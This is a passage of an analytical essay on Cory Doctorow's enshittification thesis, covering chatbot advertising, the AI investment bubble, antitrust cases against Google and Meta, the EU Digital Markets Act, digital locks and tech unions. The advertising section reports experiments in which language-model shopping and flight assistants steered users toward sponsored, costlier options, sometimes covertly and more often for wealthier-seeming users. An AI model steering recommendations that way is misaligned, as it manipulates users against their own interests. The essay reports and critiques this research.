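|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

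Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled their share compared with search. Labels didn't reduce that share by a statistically significant amount. This is limited evidence against ChatGPT's current ads, because in the experiment the chatbot itself recommended the books it labelled. A labelled ad beside an independent answer is closer to the 26.8% case. The results are a better guide to what would happen if OpenAI gave up that independence, and to how much money it could make by doing so.

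The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the buyers didn't necessarily lose anything. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested a case where the customer clearly loses. They set up 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines but didn't require it. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

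On average, the models also recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to people who seemed poor (49%). This is close to what Doctorow calls twiddling, because the chatbot adjusts its sales pitch to each person. Newer models may behave differently. The large differences between the models tested suggest that companies have some control over the tendency.

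The experiments are also relevant to Doctorow's claim that companies can hide the decline. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that ordinary users can't check whether a company has biased its answers towards a product. A traveller sees one recommendation, much as an Uber driver sees one offer. Wu and colleagues could see the pattern because they ran each test 100 times. Researchers can do the same with a finished chatbot, though they would find it harder to detect a bias that varied with each user's history. So Doctorow is right about what individual users can see, but a company that biased everyone's answers would risk getting caught.

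Users who suspect bias can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test and found that a request of about thirty tokens, the word fragments that models process, removed most of the sponsored recommendations. The best version of the request cut their rate 47-fold on average in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users have to know they need it, and fewer than a quarter of the shoppers whom the chatbot openly pushed towards sponsored books noticed any bias.

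### The bubble argument

Doctorow's pessimism about the economics comes from his view of why companies are putting so much money into AI, which he explained to Current Affairs in 2025. Investors pay more for a share of a company's profits if they expect the company to grow. At a Harvard event reported by Larkin (2026) in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, he said a mature company is typically worth 10 to 20 times its annual earnings and a growing tech company about twice that. A company earning $10 billion a year might therefore be worth $150 billion if mature and $300 billion if growing. The growing company can also use its highly valued shares to buy rivals and hire star engineers, while the mature one needs cash.

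This becomes a problem for a monopolist that, like Google in search, has few new customers left to win. If investors in the $300 billion company noticed that its growth was over, it could lose half its value without any fall in profits. Doctorow argues that such companies need a series of stories about the next market they will conquer. His examples include online video, the metaverse, blockchain, AI and, most recently, superintelligence. He accepts that executives may believe these stories. He told Salon (2026) that AI has produced the biggest tech bubble ever because its promoters promise to replace workers.

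The argument helps explain why Google, Meta and Microsoft promote AI so hard. It explains less about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no old monopoly to protect. It also doesn't prove that AI will disappoint, because a company that badly needs a new market may still find one.

In 2025 Doctorow put the AI industry's revenue at $45 billion a year and its investment at about $700 billion. Even if all the revenue were profit, earning the money back would take more than 15 years. He expects the chips to wear out long before then, and compared using them as security for a long loan to "staking a trout as collateral".

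Doctorow also thought the $45 billion was inflated. In his example, Microsoft gives OpenAI $10 billion in credits for its cloud computing service, which OpenAI records as investment. OpenAI then spends the credits at Microsoft, which records $10 billion in revenue. He said this accounted for $10 billion or $20 billion of the total, depending on whose books one used. Only the lower figure makes sense, because investment isn't revenue.

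By late 2026 Doctorow's revenue figure was out of date. OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2023, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* described rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic on "tens of billions in annualized revenue". But costs have risen too. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year now, and a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. Customers are willing to pay for AI, but it is still unclear whether they will pay enough to cover the investment. At Harvard in autumn 2026, Doctorow still called AI "the money-losingest thing the human race has ever done".

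He also told Current Affairs that the number of foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, "could be zero" in a few years. A year later there was no sign of this. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. The few years aren't over, but the number is unlikely to reach zero even if the industry collapses, because people already have copies of the open-weight models. Doctorow expects to use them himself. In the same interview he advised planning for a crash that would leave behind cheap chips, unemployed statisticians and plenty of open-source models. He probably means that nobody will pay to train new models on this scale, which is a more plausible prediction.

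### The 2026 book on AI

Doctorow wrote *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in the summer of 2025, and it came out in June 2026. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) finds its argument "somewhat similar" to that of *Enshittification*. The new book applies the idea of the reverse centaur to generative AI, for example to junior lawyers whose main job is to take the blame when a model makes a mistake. Doctorow also opposes extending copyright law to cover AI training, because he thinks media companies would make artists sign the new rights over to them. He dismisses AI catastrophe as "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", since talk of dangerously powerful AI helps to sell it. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* admires most of the book but rejects this part. Doctorow argues that a program for guessing words won't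 become conscious, and the reviewer replies that a virus isn't conscious either and can still do enormous harm. The reviewer is right that companies' motives for talking about a danger don't settle whether it exists. To rule it out, Doctorow would have to show that the models will stay too weak to be dangerous, which the financial argument can't do. He told the Harvard audience that the book was "the greatest literary blunder of his life", because he had hoped to calm the panic about AI and ended up in more conversations about it.

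## The remedies, and the critics who doubt them

Doctorow argues that online services decay because four restraints on their owners have failed, and he proposes restoring all four. He would revive competition through antitrust law, regulation through rules that officials can enforce, interoperability by repealing the laws that protect digital locks, and workers' power through unions. He puts little faith in boycotts. As Nelson summarises the book, a New Year's resolution to stop shopping at Amazon won't fix the problem.

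### Antitrust and the consumer welfare standard

Doctorow wants governments to block mergers such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram and to break up companies that have grown too powerful. He praises Lina Khan, who tried to do this as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. He also wants American courts to abandon the "consumer welfare standard", which they adopted in the late twentieth century. Under this standard, as NPR explains it, judges consider whether a company measurably harms consumers, usually through higher prices, rather than how big or powerful it is. That makes it hard to challenge a merger like the Instagram one. Instagram had about a dozen employees, and its app was free, so the merger could not be shown to raise its price.

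The legal scholar Robert Bork made the best-known case for the standard in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that earlier antitrust law had often protected inefficient firms from rivals who charged less. A company may be large because its products are cheaper or better, in which case breaking it up hurts its customers. Defenders add that companies can know in advance what is legal when there is a single test, and that judges can count worse quality as a harm even when a product is free.

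These defenders could also cite Doctorow's own account of the Trump administration. He told Current Affairs that it practises "boss politics antitrust", first pursuing the companies that make the president angriest. His example was a $14 billion takeover of the networking company Juniper, which the Justice Department challenged and then allowed after lobbying by the president's allies. (He named the buyer as Cisco, but it was Hewlett Packard Enterprise.) A vaguer standard would give such officials more room to reward friends, although the existing one did not stop them from allowing this deal.

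The government can also win under existing law. Judge Mehta found that Google held an illegal monopoly even though its search engine is free. But by September 2026 American enforcers had failed in all three attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the latest case, over Google's advertising technology, a Virginia judge ordered the company to open the business to rivals but let Google keep all of it.

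Mehta's final judgment in the search case, dated 5 December 2025, runs for six years and requires Google to share part of its search index with qualified competitors. But Mehta refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser or stop paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. The default agreements at issue were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

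Competition from generative AI was only one of the reasons for Mehta's decision. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) notes that the technology was almost absent when the case began in 2020. In September 2025 he wrote that it had changed the course of the case, because AI companies had the money and products to challenge Google in a way that older search engines never had. This made him more cautious about banning the payments. He also worried that a ban would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depend on them. He rejected the Chrome sale largely because Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal conduct.

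The judgment also limits Google's contracts for its AI apps, so this antitrust remedy already covers a chatbot. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, argued in August 2026 that the rise of Google's Gemini showed the limits were too weak. That evidence is ambiguous, because a chatbot can gain users by being good as well as by coming from the company that owns Android. Both sides have appealed. The states say that without a ban on payments for default status, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google have asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026.

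The FTC's case to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp failed in November 2025, and the agency is appealing. In its defence, Meta says that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If people mostly watch strangers' videos there, Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and is not a monopolist. Meta's defence therefore relies on a change that its users complain about and that Doctorow uses as proof of decay.

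The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, has taken Meta's side. It objects to how the FTC describes competition and consumer behaviour, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The Chamber was addressing the lawsuit, but a believer in markets could make the same objection to Doctorow's book and argue that a company that has to compete with TikTok for attention can't be "too big to care". This is a good argument about attention, but it is weaker for someone who joined Facebook to hear from friends, because TikTok is a poor replacement for that.

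The FTC's monopoly case against Amazon is due for trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027, according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026), although Amazon argued in October over whether that date was still realistic. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports that the FTC and 22 states also sued Amazon on 31 August 2026, alleging that it secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion. If proven, the overcharging would be better evidence that Amazon abuses its business customers than the disputed fee totals are, because merchants can't judge whether an advertisement is worth its price when Amazon has rigged that price.

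Doctorow's history of IBM suggests that an antitrust case can change a company's behavior even if the government doesn't win. Three administrations pursued IBM for twelve years before Ronald Reagan's dropped the case. According to Current Affairs' account of the book, the scrutiny led IBM to stop some of its worst practices, which gave Microsoft and Apple their opening. It is hard to know how much of IBM's restraint came from the lawsuit, but if Doctorow is right, the failed break-ups are weaker evidence against antitrust than they seem.

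The boldest antitrust proposal for AI itself comes from Tim Wu, a law professor whose book *The Age of Extraction* Lucky reviewed together with Doctorow's. Wu would bar firms such as Google and Microsoft from controlling AI platforms, so that new companies could challenge them. But Google is also one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and barring it would leave chatbot users with one fewer option.

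### Privacy law and the right to leave

Among regulations, Doctorow gives priority to privacy law. Such a law could forbid data brokers to sell credit records to the hiring apps that, by his account, check nurses' debts. Uber would be harder to stop in this way, because the law would also have to restrict what companies do with data they collect themselves. (Doctorow draws the link to nurses' pay; the difficulty with Uber is an inference from how he says its scheme works.)

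He also prefers rules that are easy to administer. An official can check whether Amazon lets departing customers take their Kindle books with them just by trying to open the files elsewhere. Checking whether a platform does enough about harassment is harder, because the official has to define harassment, read disputed posts and judge whether the company took reasonable care.

Doctorow's model for this right to leave is the American rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change carriers. He told Current Affairs that the rule had been "massively powerful" at disciplining the phone companies, since an unhappy customer can switch within minutes. A similar rule could require Twitter to forward messages to people who have moved to a rival network such as Bluesky or Mastodon. He compared building rival networks without such a rule to building good housing in West Germany for East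 Germans and forgetting about the wall.

Doctorow's right to leave could be extended to chatbots, though he does not propose this himself. It would cover a person's past conversations, saved preferences and the instructions they have given an agent. It would make little difference today, when changing chatbots is easy, but it would be easier to pass before companies had profits from lock-in to defend.

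The European Union has gone furthest with rules of this kind. Its Digital Markets Act sets out in advance what a small group of very large companies, the "gatekeepers", must and must not do (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Markets Act*). An antitrust authority, by contrast, usually has to prove harm after the fact. In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to the rules, and the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its app store, according to *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and this fine was well under 1% of Google's.

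A week earlier, the Commission had applied the law to AI by ordering Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android's features that Gemini has (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Stan (2026) explains in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act* that the 60% of EU users who have Android phones will be able to choose another assistant, wake it by voice and have it act inside other apps, for example to book a taxi. Google must also share search data with competitors.

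The order addresses the danger that a company which controls the phone will make its own agent the only convenient one, but it is slow. Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, and users will get the Android changes from July 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). That three-year delay is long given how fast AI changes, and it supports Doctorow's preference for rules that need less interpretation.

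The law's benefits are also in dispute. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) put "delayed features and unclear benefits" in its headline. Apple held back a feature that displays an iPhone's screen on a Mac, and blamed the DMA. Only Europeans miss out on such features, but people elsewhere sometimes benefit from EU rules too. Jain recalls in *The Cory Doctorow Doctrine* that when a separate EU rule required a standard charging port, Apple put it on every new iPhone because a special version for Europe would have cost too much. Software is easier to vary by country, so Americans may never see the Android changes.

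### Digital locks

The DMA requires a company to cooperate with its rivals. Doctorow's more distinctive proposal would let outsiders make compatible products without the company's permission. The main obstacle in the United States is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software, or supplying tools to do so.

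HP, for example, puts a chip in each ink cartridge, and its printers reject cartridges they don't recognise. A rival selling cheaper ink has to bypass that check, which HP can call illegal circumvention, and anyone who does this wilfully for profit risks prison. Doctorow argues that a manufacturer can turn ordinary competition into a crime by adding a little software. If a printer is yours, he writes, it is "none of HP's goddamned business whose ink you use". His other example is his garage door opener, whose app shows him seven advertisements each time he uses it.

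American courts have sometimes read the law more narrowly than this. In 2004 one appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, which had used the DMCA against a supplier of cartridge chips, and another ruled against a maker of garage door openers that had sued over a universal remote control. A third appeals court took a broader view in 2010. So Doctorow overstates how clearly the law forbids rival ink. But a small company can't count on a court reading the law narrowly, and the cost of a lawsuit may be enough to keep it from selling rival ink.

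Section 1201 remains in force. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, including some for repair, but they protect only the person who breaks the lock. Selling that person the necessary tool is still illegal, and few people can write their own. Canada changed its version of the law in November 2024 to allow circumvention for repair and interoperability, but Doctorow complained that the change left the same gap. He has since urged Canada to repeal its version entirely in response to American tariffs.

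Repealing laws on digital locks would not have saved Beeper Mini, an app released in December 2023 that let Android users exchange encrypted messages with iPhone owners. Its developers had worked out how Apple's iMessage service operates, but Apple blocked the app within days by changing what its servers accepted. Apple could do that with or without a law on digital locks. An app that depends on another company's servers needs a rule that forces the company to give it access.

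Apple said it had acted because Beeper Mini put users' security and privacy at risk, including through spam and phishing. This concern was reasonable, since an outsider who can imitate an iPhone can also send spam to a billion of them. But ordinary text messages between iPhones and Android phones were then unencrypted, so Beeper Mini probably made its users safer from eavesdroppers. Apple was protecting both its users and its market, and it alone decided which risks mattered.

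The European orders show how a regulator can take part of that decision away from the company. The search data is the more sensitive of the two. In 2006 AOL published the searches of some 650,000 people with their names removed, and reporters soon identified a woman from her searches. The Commission therefore requires several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess a recipient's security before sharing the data, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*. On Android, Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* finds that the final order gave Google back some of the control that the April draft had taken away. That control makes the phones safer only if Google doesn't use security as an excuse to refuse competitors.

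Repealing Section 1201 would help more with algorithmic management than with chatbots, although this is again an inference. A driver's app runs on the driver's own phone, where another program can read or alter it, as the Indonesian taxi riders' apps do. A commercial chatbot runs on its owner's servers, so there is no digital lock that repeal would let the user break.

### Unions, and an app that showed the tips

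The book's evidence for workers' power comes from Google in 2018. Nelson quotes the book as saying that "Googlers had their bosses on the run". Employees found out about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a military project. They made both public and threatened to walk out. Google abandoned both projects. On 1 November employees walked out over a $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, an executive who had faced a sexual harassment complaint. Google then stopped forcing employees to take such complaints to private arbitration.

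It didn't last. In 2019 Google fired four of the most outspoken organisers. Google said they had searched through colleagues' work in breach of its data rules, while the four said Google was punishing them for organising. In 2023 the company laid off 12,000 people. Doctorow concludes that tech workers need unions now that they are no longer scarce, though he writes that union membership in tech "is so low it can barely be charted".

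Unions would probably do more for workers than for users. American employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over what they make. A contract could protect an engineer from dismissal for refusing to degrade a product, but the company could still look for someone else to do it. Unions do ordinarily bargain over quotas, surveillance and pay, and over AI when an employer imposes it. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Uber classes its drivers as contractors, who have no federal right to unionise, but Massachusetts and California have given drivers that right under state law.

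Workers can also use their own software. DoorDash's delivery app hides part of the tip when it offers a driver a job. For example, two offers might both show $7 even though one customer has promised another $9. The driver can't tell them apart, and may turn down the better one or lose money on the other after paying for fuel. A startup called Para built an app that showed drivers the full amount. Nelson writes that Doctorow wants young people to build more apps like it.

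If thousands of drivers let an app like Para's record the offers they receive, the records could also provide the missing evidence on algorithmic wage discrimination, and a union could use the results in negotiations.

### Is it enough?

Skopic, in his Current Affairs review, agrees with most of these proposals but calls them palliatives. Doctorow traces the decay to companies' wish to charge as much and spend as little as possible, and his remedies could restrain companies from acting on that wish but would not remove it. Skopic prefers public ownership. He suggests a national search engine without advertising, and points out that Google's founders once warned that advertising gave search engines "mixed incentives" and wanted a competitor "in the academic realm". His other model is Direct File, a free government website for filing taxes, which the Trump administration ended after the site's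 opponents lobbied against it.

Doctorow replied in his interview with the magazine that he didn't want Viktor Orbán as his internet provider or Donald Trump as his content moderator. He wants governments to build shared infrastructure and let many others operate on it. A town could lay conduit and fibre-optic cable, for instance, and a library, cooperative, small firm or group of friends could use them to sell or share internet access. The United States once had a version of this, when AT&T had to rent space in its facilities to competitors and dozens of companies sold broadband over its lines.

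Doctorow and Skopic disagree less than they seem to. Direct File left people free to use a commercial program, so it would fit Doctorow's scheme well. They disagree about Facebook, which Skopic would consider making public property and Doctorow thinks shouldn't exist at its present size. Doctorow's position is stronger here, because users couldn't leave the only large social network if the state owned it, either. But Skopic is right that regulated companies will keep trying to weaken the restraints on them. They have done so before, and Doctorow's remedies depend on voters and workers resisting them indefinitely.

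ArtReview's *'Enshittification' by Cory Doctorow, Reviewed* doubts that the good internet can return. It finds Doctorow vague about the economics of the 2000s, when a long credit boom paid for the early platforms, and about the stagnation and austerity that followed. It argues that ending monopoly "won't fix why we're no better off than before". This is a fair objection to the "everything" in the book's subtitle and to any hope of getting subsidised taxi rides back. But lower fees for Amazon's sellers and a right to leave Facebook would be worth having even in a stagnant economy.

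Nelson thinks that "consumer desires and the unwisdom of crowds" explain much of what went wrong online, and that Doctorow overlooks this by blaming a few rich villains. He still admires the book for giving people something to do besides blaming themselves. His point matters most for the remedies that rely on users' choices. Facebook filled its feed with strangers' videos partly because people were spending their time watching such videos on TikTok instead. People who gain the right to leave a platform and take all their friends with them may move to the app that is hardest to put down.
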